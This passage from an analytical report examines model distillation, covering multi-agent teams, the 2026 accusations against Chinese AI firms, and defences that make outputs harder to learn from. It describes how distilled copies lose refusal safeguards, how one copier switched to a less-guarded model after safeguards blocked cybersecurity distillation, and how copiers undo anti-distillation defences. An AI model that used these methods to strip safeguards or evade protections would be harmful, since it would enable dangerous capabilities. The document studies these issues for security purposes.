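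It is hard to tell how much of this improvement came from the debate, because the main experiments did not test a single copy of Qwen3-32B as the teacher, and it might have taught the students many of the same steps. Luo and colleagues did compare their method, which uses graded steps, with one in which a model learns from its own attempts. Their method raised the GSM8K score by 1.62 points, and the other raised it by 0.99.

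The "answers only" column is more favorable to Goertzel's position. Four of the five students got worse when they were trained on conclusions without reasoning. If outsiders can see a network's conclusions but not its members' discussions, training on those conclusions might even harm a student that can already reason.

### Keeping the tools and dropping the meetings

Many teams of agents divide up the work instead of debating. For example, one agent plans, another writes code and a third checks it. Xu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *From Multi-Agent to Single-Agent*, converted such teams into written instructions for one agent, without changing any weights. They separated what a team has, such as software tools and expert knowledge, from how it works, such as the order of its steps and the checks between them.

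Their clearest result came from estimating cause and effect, such as how much a training scheme raised people's wages. They gave a single agent the team's tools and knowledge, then tested whether adding the team's procedure helped. The procedure raised the agent's score by 19.6 points when they graded its choice of statistical method, but lowered it by 10.3 points when they graded the same problems on how close the final number was to the truth. Several methods can produce an accurate estimate, and a rigid procedure rules some of them out.

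To predict which way this would go, they ran an agent repeatedly on the same problem and compared every pair of runs. Their measure is

*F* = 1 − (rank correlation between difference in behaviour and difference in score)

When *F* is near zero, runs that behave very differently also get very different scores, so following a procedure that works is useful. When *F* is near 1, a run's behaviour is a poor predictor of its score. Across 16 comparisons, the benefit of the team's procedure tended to fall as *F* rose, with a correlation of −0.80.

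So a fork may not need to copy the way a group organises itself, and may sometimes do better without it. But Xu and colleagues' method always keeps the tools that work, and a thief would have to get hold of them. A student can learn when to search a database or run an experiment, but training doesn't give it a password or a laboratory. A thief could easily replace search engines and programming software, but not a hospital's live records.

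### Private records and extra hands

In these experiments, nothing about the teams was hidden from whoever trained the student. Goertzel proposes leaving private data on the machines of the members who own it, so a student could learn from it only through the network's answers.

How much this protects the network depends on what the thief wants. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patient records and answers 500 questions about them. The answers may reveal that a drug works badly in people over 80, and a student model trained on them can learn and keep using that fact. But it will have no information about patients nobody asked about. General lessons leak more easily than individual records, and they are usually more useful to someone building a rival system.

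A large group can also make more attempts. Chen and colleagues' student scored 52.3 per cent on GSM8K with one answer per problem, and 67.4 per cent when it wrote ten answers and took the most common one. Training had not captured the benefit of repeated attempts, but the student's owner could get some of it by running the student more often. The ten answers took about 1,400 tokens, more than twice as many as the team's discussion, so the student no longer saved tokens. The team scored 92.1 per cent.

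For problems where a computer can recognise success, extra machines mostly save time. Suppose each attempt takes an hour and has a one in 1,000 chance of succeeding. A network with 1,000 machines has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success within an hour. A fork with ten machines has a 1 per cent chance, but reaches 63 per cent in a little over four days. That delay could be decisive for someone defending against an attack already under way, but it would matter little to an attacker with months to prepare.

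### Two networks of hospitals

Fresh information is harder for a fork to replace. For example, two networks might each link 1,000 hospitals and advise doctors on which antibiotic to prescribe. A hospital working alone might pick the right drug for 70 per cent of its patients, and joining either network would raise this to 90 per cent.

The first network's advantage is a learned policy. Over many years, its members have worked out how to combine a patient's symptoms, history and test results. No hospital saw enough cases to learn this alone, but the result is a fixed rule that would work anywhere.

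The second network's rule, which anyone could look up, is to prescribe the drug to which the fewest local infections are resistant. The network's advantage is that every hospital reports its latest laboratory results each morning.

Someone now copies both networks completely, including that day's results. Both forks start at 90 per cent. A year later, the first fork is still at 90 per cent, provided that the diseases haven't changed much. The second fork still has its policy, but without live information its results are a year old. If it loses 2 percentage points a month, it falls back to 70 per cent after ten months, no better than a hospital on its own.

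Distilling the second network from its answers would be harder still. Write its advice as

*a* = *f*(*q*, *x*)

where *q* is the patient's details and *x* is the morning's results. A student that sees *q*, *x* and *a* can learn the rule *f*. A student that sees only *q* and *a* will find that identical patients get different advice on different days. If the network recommends one drug on 70 per cent of days and another on the rest, the student can do no better than always recommend the first, and it will match the network 70 per cent of the time. More examples would not help, because *x* is missing from all of them.

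But a network that changes over time is not necessarily hard to copy. Cerqueira (2021) compressed forecasting ensembles that adapt over time into single models, which predicted about as well with much less computation. A forecasting model takes the latest measurements as input, so the student had the equivalent of *x* in the example.

The second fork could also recruit hospitals, and it might not need many. Suppose 20 per cent of infections are resistant to some drug. With one test from each hospital, the network's estimate from 1,000 hospitals will typically be off by about 1.3 percentage points, and the fork's estimate from 50 hospitals by about 5.7. The fork's estimate is still accurate enough to show that this drug is a better choice than one that fails half the time. The fork would do much worse with an outbreak that only one town's hospital had seen.

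Goertzel describes his network's intelligence as something the whole network does, rather than an object someone could capture. This fits the second network of hospitals much better than the first. His controller would share features with both. It would use live information, but he values it mainly for what it has learned about reasoning, which is a policy. Protecting it would therefore depend mainly on keeping that policy secret.

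The distinction also affects which dangers the network could contain. An attack on computer systems may depend on knowing which ones are vulnerable this week, and a fork cut off from the network would soon lose track of that, but knowledge of chemistry doesn't go out of date in the same way.

### From 20 agents to a worldwide network

The teams in these experiments had between three and 20 agents, whereas Goertzel hopes for a network that spans the world. Adding more members of the same kind probably would not make a group much harder to distil. According to Microsoft's account, an ensemble of 100 networks is typically no better than an ensemble of ten. When Luo and colleagues enlarged their debating team from five agents to ten and then 20, their student with eight billion weights improved slightly, by less each time. The student with 0.6 billion weights did not improve and sometimes got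 worse, apparently because it was too small to handle the longer and more varied reasoning.

A more important difference is that the members of these teams were so similar. Each could attempt the whole problem alone, and teamwork added only a few points. Luo and colleagues used a team of five different models, but all five were general-purpose and worked on the same kind of question. One student model gained about half a point and the other about two.

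Hinton and colleagues built something closer to a network of specialists. Working with 100 million images in 15,000 categories, they added networks that each focused on a group of easily confused categories, such as types of bridge or models of car. Their paper does not show that all the specialists' knowledge can be distilled into one network. Distilling a worldwide network into one model would pose the same problem on a much larger scale, and the model would need enough weights to store whatever it could not look up. However, a thief could start from an open-weight model far larger than any student in these experiments.

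The tasks were also short, and the researchers knew the answers, so they could discard reasoning that had gone wrong. An investigation that takes a network months, such as finding out why a drug slows ageing in flies, may have no known answer to check against. Anyone copying the network would then have to guess which of its steps had been useful.

The people who trained these students had complete records of what every agent wrote. An outsider would have only the network's answers, and a member would have those plus its own part of the discussions. The experiments are therefore most relevant to a fork by insiders who have kept the records, and Goertzel's secret sharing is meant to prevent any such group from having a full set.

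## What distillation of commercial models has achieved

Customers of a commercial model see only its answers, but developers began training rival models on those answers soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The first attempts were small and cheap. By mid-2023, several teams had trained models such as Alpaca, Vicuna and Koala on text from OpenAI's models. Vicuna's developers said it had reached 90 per cent of ChatGPT's quality, and many people in the industry concluded that the leading companies would soon lose their advantage.

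In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this belief. They trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online and other public examples of its answers. About 70 crowd workers then compared these models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which model had written each answer. They rated about 70 per cent of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

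On standard tests of exam questions, trivia and programming, however, the imitations did no better than the same models had before the training, and sometimes did worse. They had learned how ChatGPT writes. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the original model also gave a list only 13 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for the imitation and 83 per cent for ChatGPT itself when asked again. One imitation answered a technical question about machine learning with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, just as ChatGPT had, but the content was completely wrong. Crowd workers who lacked the expertise or the time to check could easily miss such errors.

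Copying a single skill worked much better. The researchers had ChatGPT write and answer about 6,000 trivia questions, then trained models on only those questions and answers. The table gives scores on a separate set of trivia questions, where ChatGPT scored 31.

| Model | Before imitation | Trained on general conversations | Trained on trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion weights | 17 | 10 | 22 |
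| LLaMA, 13 billion weights | 20 | 15 | 27 |

Training on the trivia questions closed nearly two thirds of the gap between the larger model and ChatGPT, while training on the general conversations widened it. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets most of its ability from its original training, and that a small amount of imitation mainly changes how it presents knowledge it already has. To match ChatGPT broadly, a copier would need either an enormous, varied set of answers or a much better starting model, and some copiers now have both.

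### From answers to reasoning

The answers that copiers can collect have also become more useful. In 2023 copiers could get ChatGPT's conclusions but usually little of the reasoning behind them. OpenAI's o1, released in late 2024, reasons at length before it answers. DeepSeek's R1, released a few months later, does the same and shows its reasoning in full. Smaller models trained on R1's output made large gains on hard tests, unlike the 2023 imitations of ChatGPT. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that distilling R1 takes around 4 billion tokens, about 27 times as much text as Gudibande and colleagues used.

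American companies generally hide the full reasoning of their best models, partly to prevent distillation. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert says this reasoning is what copiers most want. He explains that developers use it early in post-training, often with about a million prompts, to get a model to start reasoning usefully. He thinks the data would be very hard to train on without it. A long process of filtering, further training and reinforcement learning follows.

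Some of this work is public. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. In one paper, from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1 and had another OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to train Qwen2.5-72B, an Alibaba model with 72 billion weights. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction is that a team can keep a good answer to an expensive question and train on it as often as it likes.

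### The accusations of 2026

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy skills from its Claude models (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). It counted more than 16 million exchanges, each roughly one prompt and its reply. Most concerned programming, using software tools and long tasks that a model carries out on its own.

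OpenAI and Google made similar complaints that month. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to harvest its models' outputs, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*. Lawfare reported that Google had described an attack involving 100,000 queries to Gemini. In an April memo, the White House accused Chinese organisations of copying American models on an industrial scale.

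The largest accusation concerned Alibaba. In a letter to two US senators dated 10 June, Anthropic said that operators linked to the company had held more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June, through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment for *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, reported much higher figures. The table lists its counts, which are all minimums.

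| Company | When Anthropic reported it | Period covered | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | Not given | 150,000 |
| Moonshot | February | Not given | 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | February | Not given | 13 million |
| Alibaba | June | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million |
| Alibaba | September | May to July | 151 million |
| Moonshot | September | May to July | 23 million |
| DeepSeek | September | 14 days in July | 12.1 million |
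| Zhipu (Z.ai) | September | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | September | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 |

The two Alibaba periods overlap, so their counts cannot simply be added together.

Anthropic made the counts and decided which accounts belonged to which company. It says it relied on technical details of the requests, which in DeepSeek's case led to particular researchers. It also says other companies sometimes saw the same activity on their own services. Outsiders can't check these claims because Anthropic has not released the underlying records. In *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, therefore treats the February and June counts as Anthropic's allegations.

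Even accurate counts of exchanges would not show how many training examples the companies obtained. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and showed those customers Claude's replies. It says Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training. Zhipu used most of its exchanges in one ten-day period to clean up material it had already collected, and Alibaba also used Claude as an assistant in its own AI research. Anthropic has not published how long the exchanges were or how much any of the Chinese models improved.

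The US government added its own accusations on 8 September in NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. They listed the American models each company allegedly copied and the skills it wanted, such as legal work, mathematics and software engineering. But they gave few exact quantities, describing the total only as billions of tokens across millions of exchanges.

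Some details are hard to reconcile. The agencies say that DeepSeek used several American models, including GPT-5, to train R1 and V3. GPT-5 came out more than six months after R1, so it could have contributed only to later versions. They also say that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have affected K3. Anthropic's September report describes an attempt to copy from Fable, but by Zhipu rather than Moonshot.

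The next day, a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry called the agencies' charges groundless and said distillation is a neutral technique that developers use everywhere, including in America, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) in the state-run Global Times. The ministry also threatened to retaliate if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. In July, it had already accused American firms of training on Chinese models, according to AFP's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026).

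Much of the argument over distillation is about permission. Distillation is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competing ones. A US official told Reuters that Chinese officials, at a July meeting in Chengdu, described distillation as standard practice and said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property. Some Chinese developers have reported in their own papers that they train on American models' answers. In April 2025, for example, Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material for smaller Qwen models. People dispute how much of this happens, whether it involves fraud and how much it helps.

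### The price of 28.8 million exchanges

A rough calculation shows how cheap the answers might be. Suppose that Claude wrote 2,000 tokens in each of the exchanges in the June letter, and that the copier paid $15 per million tokens:

28.8 million × 2,000 × $15 / 1 million = $864,000

Both figures are assumptions. Replies with long reasoning or a lot of code could be much longer than 2,000 tokens. Lambert suggested 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange in his analysis of the February figures, *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, in his newsletter Interconnects. Epoch AI estimated that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from its 13 million exchanges, or about 7,700 each. The table applies these estimates to the 28.8 million exchanges.

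| Tokens per exchange | Basis | Total tokens | Cost at $15 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | Assumption | 58 billion | $0.9 million |
| 7,700 | Epoch AI, for MiniMax | 222 billion | $3.3 million |
| 10,000 | Interconnects, low | 288 billion | $4.3 million |
| 25,000 | Interconnects, high | 720 billion | $10.8 million |

These totals leave out the cost of the prompts, and a price of $30 would double them. But the three US agencies say Chinese companies cut their costs by buying subscriptions in bulk. For the 151 million exchanges Anthropic reported in September, the same range of lengths gives a total of $4.5 million to $57 million.

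The highest figure in the table is about a twentieth of the nearly $200 million that Google reportedly spent on training Gemini Ultra, so the price of the answers is not much of an obstacle for a company the size of Alibaba. This counts against Goertzel's claim that imitation is expensive.

But copying a model takes more than its answers. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who leads a research centre on security and technology at Georgetown University, told senators in April that distillation can let a developer speed up or skip some stages of training, but cannot steal a whole model (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). Alibaba still had to train its Qwen models on ordinary text, pay its researchers and run its own reinforcement learning.

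The same distinction matters for DeepSeek's claim to have trained V3 for $5.6 million. The NSA, CISA and FBI call this figure misleading because it omits the cost of the data that DeepSeek took from American models. Buying 100 billion tokens at $15 per million would have added only $1.5 million. The models' owners had already paid most of the cost of producing that data when they developed the models.

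### How much distillation explains

The NSA, CISA and FBI describe distillation as the core of the six companies' development strategy. They infer this from the size and sophistication of the campaigns, which is weak evidence because a company's effort does not show how much it gained. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

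All of these people may have reasons to favor one conclusion. US officials want to justify tighter controls on chips, and people close to Chinese developers may want the developers to get credit for their work. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and supports chip controls. It argues that people who see Chinese progress as evidence that the controls have failed are overlooking distillation.

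Toner thought there was strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models, but that distillation was unlikely to be the only reason they keep up, or even the main one. She noted that public information did not show how much it contributes. Beren took a similar view in a June blog post, *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026). He considered a stronger model's answers an efficient way to get a new model reasoning, but doubted that losing access to such answers would badly hamper Chinese companies.

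Lambert tried to judge the effect from the amount of data. He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model. MiniMax and Moonshot had perhaps 150 billion to 400 billion tokens between them, which he thought could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. Olmo 3, an open model he helped build, used 20 billion tokens at a similar stage. But he wrote this in February. By his method, DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks of July would come to at least 121 billion tokens, so his estimate of the effect on DeepSeek may be out of date.

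Lambert's other argument has held up better. Companies now get much of their models' ability from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts. Another model's answers cannot replace those attempts, and generating them takes most of the computing power. Lambert therefore expects distillation to matter less as reinforcement learning grows. He thinks distillation helps most when a developer enters a field where American models are far ahead, such as advanced physics, and needs good examples to start from. He adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, so a copier may do just as well with a weaker one.

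Epoch AI tried to estimate how much computing power distillation saves. On one mathematics test, Qwen models trained on R1's answers reached scores that would otherwise have taken hundreds of times as much computing power in pre-training, or more. On difficult science questions, the saving was only several-fold. Across a wider range of tests, Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, although distillation was only part of the reason. Epoch AI tentatively concluded that distillation can reduce the computing power a company needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold.

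Many Chinese developers face a gap of about that size. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. If distillation made computing power go three times as far, a company with a tenth of its rival's resources could train as though it had three tenths. It would still need to close the remaining gap through its own engineering or settle for a weaker model. Distillation could therefore be essential to a company's strategy without being responsible for most of its progress.

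### Why a shrinking gap doesn't settle it

Epoch AI also combines the results of more than 50 tests into a single score for each model. By SCSP's reading of its chart, the best American model was about 26 points ahead of the best Chinese one in September 2023. The lead shrank to about 3 points by January 2025, when R1 came out, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. In a later comparison, Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 5 points, 163 to 158.

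Several things changed at once, so test scores alone cannot separate a developer's own progress from what it gained by distillation, as SCSP notes. For example, a company's best model might improve from 130 to 145 points in a year when the company distils a rival, hires better engineers and doubles its computing power. Its score would be the same whether distillation contributed 12 of the 15 points or only two.

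The timing is also weak evidence that distillation narrowed the gap. The agencies trace the campaigns back to at least late 2024, near the end of the period when the gap shrank most. Earlier progress must have come from something else, or from distillation that the agencies did not describe. The gap then widened during 2025, although the agencies say that several Chinese companies were distilling American models that year. Distillation may still have helped, because American companies were improving too, and the gap might have been wider without it.

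The best test would be to train the same model twice, with and without the answers from American models, and compare the results. Only the Chinese companies could do this. The next best test would be to cut off their access and see what happens. Some people already attribute delays at Chinese companies to American countermeasures.

Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, according to Just Security. Over that period the leading American models gained a huge number of users, and the United States had about 74 per cent of the world's high-end AI computing capacity, against China's 14 per cent, but neither advantage produced a lead of several years. Whatever its cause, the small gap gives some reason to doubt Goertzel's hope that a network will extend its lead as more people join it. The comparison is imperfect, because members of Goertzel's network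 would contribute their own knowledge and machines, and ChatGPT's users do not.

MiniMax's alleged campaign is also relevant to his idea that a model can stay ahead of imitators by changing. Anthropic says it released a new model during the campaign, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Changing the teacher makes the answers a copier has already collected less useful, but a copier that still has access can collect new ones.

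### Selected skills and very large students

None of these cases involved copying everything a leading model can do. The companies Anthropic accused mostly wanted reasoning, programming and tool use. The projects in the documents Reuters reviewed were often narrower still. In February 2026, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents working on programming problems, then using those plans to train a smaller model to organise such teams. Reuters concluded that distillation can preserve selected skills in cheaper systems but cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities.

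This fits the results from 2023, when training on trivia improved a model's answers to trivia questions, but training on general conversation improved little except its style. It also fits Epoch AI's view that someone copying a model can save far more computing power by targeting a few narrow skills. Epoch AI would be surprised if a distilled model a hundred times smaller than its teacher matched the teacher's broad range of abilities. It also warns that distilled models may do better on popular tests than in general use.

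The students in these disputes are large models. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro each have well over a trillion weights. Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish the sizes of their models, so outsiders cannot tell whether the students are smaller than their teachers. The disputes are therefore poor evidence that a small model can match a large one, and the experiments with R1's students are better evidence on that question. The disputes do suggest that a company with a strong model of its own can improve it by distilling a better one, as Gudibande and colleagues predicted.

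Moonshot published K3's weights, so a group with enough computing power to run the model can download it, along with anything it learned from American models. This includes groups that could not train a model with trillions of weights themselves, such as terrorist groups. They could also use K3 as the starting point for their own distillation.

### Whether copies keep the safeguards

AI companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, such as instructions for making a biological weapon. In February, Anthropic said that models built by illicit distillation were unlikely to keep these safeguards. In September, it said that the safeguards do not transfer. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that copying could also remove protections meant to keep a model's answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale"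 campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

The experimental evidence is more mixed. Gudibande and colleagues gave their imitation models prompts designed to provoke offensive text, and these models produced less of it than the original LLaMA models. The imitation models had learned from ChatGPT's conversations to decline as ChatGPT did. Safeguards can evidently pass to a student model when its training data contains examples of them.

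A later experiment had the opposite result. Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, asked Meditron-7B, a medical model, 48,000 questions from public medical datasets. They then trained a version of Llama 3 with eight billion weights on 25,000 of the answers, all to harmless questions. The whole process cost about $12. The copy closely matched Meditron on ordinary medical questions. They also tested Meditron, the copy and the original Llama 3 on requests for things like fake prescriptions and dangerous home treatments.

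| Model | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 before training | 46% |
| Meditron-7B, the teacher | 66% |
| The copy | 86% |

The copy was less safe than both its teacher, Meditron, and the model it started from, Llama 3. It had failed to learn Meditron's safeguards and had lost some of Llama 3's. Jahan and Sun point out that the training data contained no refusals, so the student had no examples of when to refuse. Meditron itself gave unsafe answers two thirds of the time, and the experiment covered only one pair of fairly small models, so it does not show how much of Claude's caution a trillion-weight student would lose.

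The two experiments are consistent if the result depends on which data the copier chooses. A model trained on ordinary conversations will pick up some refusals. A copier interested only in programming has no reason to collect refusals, and a malicious one can delete them. Copiers can also add restrictions. Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude answer politically sensitive questions in ways Chinese censors would accept, probably to train its own models to steer conversations away from those subjects.

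The teacher's safeguards can still limit what another model can copy. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to learn cybersecurity skills from Fable but gave up because Fable's safeguards made the results much less useful. Zhipu's staff then turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, which they thought had weaker safeguards. A company may therefore gain little from protecting a dangerous skill well if a competitor with a similar model protects it poorly.

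Distillation may still produce dangerous models even if every company's models refuse dangerous questions. Anthropic says its research found that a model distilled from a leading one can help people achieve dangerous capabilities in biology or cybersecurity, even when the answers it was trained on contain little about either subject. Anthropic attributes this to the distilled model learning to reason better in general. It did not publish the size of the effect, which would depend on how much the distilled model had already learned about biology or computer security. If the effect is large, a copier could ask only about mathematics and programming, never trigger a refusal, and still end up with a more dangerous model.

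## Making a model's outputs harder to learn from

Refusing dangerous questions doesn't stop a copier who asks only harmless ones, so developers have looked for ways to make ordinary answers less useful for training. This is difficult because customers and copiers receive the same text. A good defence would make a student model much worse while keeping the service almost as good for customers.

### Hiding the reasoning

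OpenAI, Anthropic and Google usually show customers a final answer and a summary of the model's reasoning, but not the full reasoning. This makes the reasoning harder for honest users to check, but doesn't make the answers less accurate.

In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues tested how well the summaries protect a model. They trained students with three billion weights on mathematics, using only what customers of Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6 can see, and then applied reinforcement learning, as a serious copier probably would. On hard problems, the students of Claude and GPT-5 mini did about as well as students trained on the full hidden reasoning. The researchers had obtained that reasoning through a security flaw, which they reported to the companies.

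In a version of the test with an open-weight teacher, students averaged 14.9 per cent after learning from summaries and 19.8 per cent after learning from full reasoning. Reinforcement learning closed nearly all of that gap on the harder problems, but closing it on the easy ones took a second round of training.

A summary that helps a reader follow a solution has to include the main steps, and a student model may need little more than that. Suppose a student solves a certain problem once in 10,000 attempts. In 64 attempts during reinforcement learning, it has less than a 1 per cent chance of succeeding even once, so it will almost certainly have no success to learn from. If the summaries raise its success rate to one in 50, the chance of at least one success is 73 per cent, and reinforcement learning can then raise the rate further.

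Some copiers may not need a teacher model. In most of the comparisons by Javaheri and colleagues, reinforcement learning alone beat distillation alone. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, averaged 64.7 per cent after reinforcement learning and 36.6 per cent after distillation. Distillation had done better in DeepSeek's own comparison on a larger Qwen model, but a newer version of that model, trained by reinforcement learning, has since scored 93.6 on the same three tests, against 91.4 for R1's student. Using both methods generally worked best. These were all mathematics problems, where a computer can check the answers. Hiding the reasoning may protect a model better in fields where answers are harder to check.

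### Nine ways of altering an answer

A company can also alter the text before sending it. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) compared nine ways of doing this, with Qwen3-14B as the teacher and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the student. The student trained on the teacher's answers to 10,000 prompts about mathematics, programming and general topics. The defences were three strengths of paraphrasing, three rates of deliberately wrong answers, two limits on length, and removing the reasoning. The table shows the strongest version of each type. Scores are percentages, except for conversation, which another model marked out of ten.

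| Defence | Student's mathematics | Student's programming | Student's conversation | Teacher's mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 91.5 | 8.20 | 78 |
| Heavy paraphrasing | 69.4 | 90.2 | 8.41 | 72 |
| 30% wrong answers | 66.6 | 93.9 | 7.63 | 60 |
| Cut off at 512 tokens | 64.4 | 93.3 | 8.10 | 68 |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4 | 93.9 | 7.74 | 13 |

Eight of the nine defences barely affected the student. Paraphrasing failed because a reworded solution still contains the same steps. Wrong answers made the student a little worse at conversation, but they harmed honest users far more, because nearly a quarter of the teacher's correct mathematics answers disappeared.

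Removing the reasoning more than halved the student's mathematics score but did not hurt its programming, perhaps because a program already shows how it solves the problem. The teacher's own score also fell, from 78.4 to 12.6 per cent, which is strange because deleting the working after a model has finished should not make its final answer less accurate. The deletion may have removed many of the answers too, in which case the student had little to learn from. Commercial services keep the answer when they hide the reasoning, so this result is a poor guide to how well hiding it protects them.

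The other results may also make the defences look weaker than they are. The student was already a capable model, and a defence can't take away much if the teacher had little to add. On the other hand, Jiang tested only the simplest kind of copier, one that asks each question once and trains on whatever answer it gets.

### Words that mislead a student

A more ambitious approach changes how the teacher picks its words. A model usually has several reasonable choices for the next token, and *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) proposes favouring the ones that are worse for a student to learn from.

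To find them, the company keeps a small stand-in for the copier's student, along with a set of test problems. In principle it could train the stand-in on each possible token and see how much worse it did on the problems, but that would take far too long. The researchers found a shortcut. They calculate once which way to move the stand-in's weights to make it worse at the problems, then save a second copy with its weights moved slightly in that direction. If the worsened copy likes a token more than the original stand-in does, training on that token would tend to push a student the same way. The harm for each token is

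harm = (ln(worsened copy's probability) − ln(stand-in's probability)) / ε

where ε is the size of the move. The teacher then picks tokens with probabilities proportional to

*e*^(ln(teacher's probability)/τ + λ × harm)

where τ is the teacher's usual temperature and λ sets the strength of the defence. The extra cost is running two small models for every token.

Suppose the teacher is about to write "therefore", with a harm of −1, or "hence", with a harm of 1. It also has a tiny chance of writing the irrelevant word "fiber", with a harm of 10. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities change as follows.

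| Strength (λ) | "therefore" | "hence" | "fiber" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% | 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 35% | 64% | 1% |
| 1 | 6% | 31% | 63% |

At the middle setting, the reader would hardly notice. At the strongest, the text falls apart.

In the experiments, the teacher was the seven-billion-weight model distilled from R1, and the copier's student was a Llama model with three billion weights. The company's stand-in for that student was a Qwen model, so the company does not need to know which model the copier is training. When the defence lowered the teacher's accuracy to 70 per cent on school word problems, students trained on its answers did worse than they had before training. Making the teacher's choices more random had the same effect only once its accuracy had fallen to 20 per cent. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) puts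 the trade-off at about a 40 per cent loss for the student when the teacher loses 20 per cent.

These defences harm honest users more than accuracy scores show. In one sample from Savani and colleagues, at a setting where the teacher was right about 71 per cent of the time, the teacher began its answer to a question about a painter's income by repeating "fiber" and apologising that its main role was to provide a kind of web request, then solved the problem correctly. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) argues that tests of these defences should measure readability as well as accuracy.

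Later methods are designed to do less damage. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) describes a method that alters only a few influential parts of the reasoning, which makes the defence harder to notice. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reports that rewriting the reasoning cut student models' accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, to about 10 per cent, close to random guessing.

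Libon and colleagues point out that researchers had tested nearly all these methods against a copier who does nothing to improve the collected text. When they repeated the antidistillation experiment with a slightly more careful copier, ordinary clean-up of the text restored much of the performance the student had lost. At the three mildest settings, a copier who could also ask at least twice as many questions restored almost all of it. A company can hardly forbid repeated questions, because honest customers also ask again when they get a wrong answer.

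Reinforcement learning may also undo the damage, but the evidence is less clear than the title of Javaheri and colleagues' paper suggests. They tested antidistillation sampling on two small student models. The table gives the models' average scores on three mathematics tests before and after reinforcement learning.

| Teacher's answers | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
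| No teacher | 24.3 | 40.3 | 12.1 | 24.3 |
| Undefended | 38.0 | 40.6 | 18.5 | 27.9 |
| Teacher 10% less accurate | 34.9 | 40.8 | 17.1 | 22.3 |
| Teacher 30% less accurate | 30.7 | 41.3 | 14.0 | 21.4 |

The Qwen students recovered their losses after reinforcement learning. But a Qwen model that had never had a teacher scored almost the same, so the defence had little benefit to remove. The Llama test is more informative because the undefended teacher added 3.6 points. The defence held in that test, and students of the defended teacher finished below the model that had no teacher. The researchers suggest that these students may simply have had a worse teacher. They also doubt that any company would accept a 10 per cent loss of accuracy for this protection.

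### The same dice for every account

Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, avoid that drawback by leaving the teacher's probabilities unchanged. A program uses random numbers to pick each token, and their method, LADS, controls those numbers.

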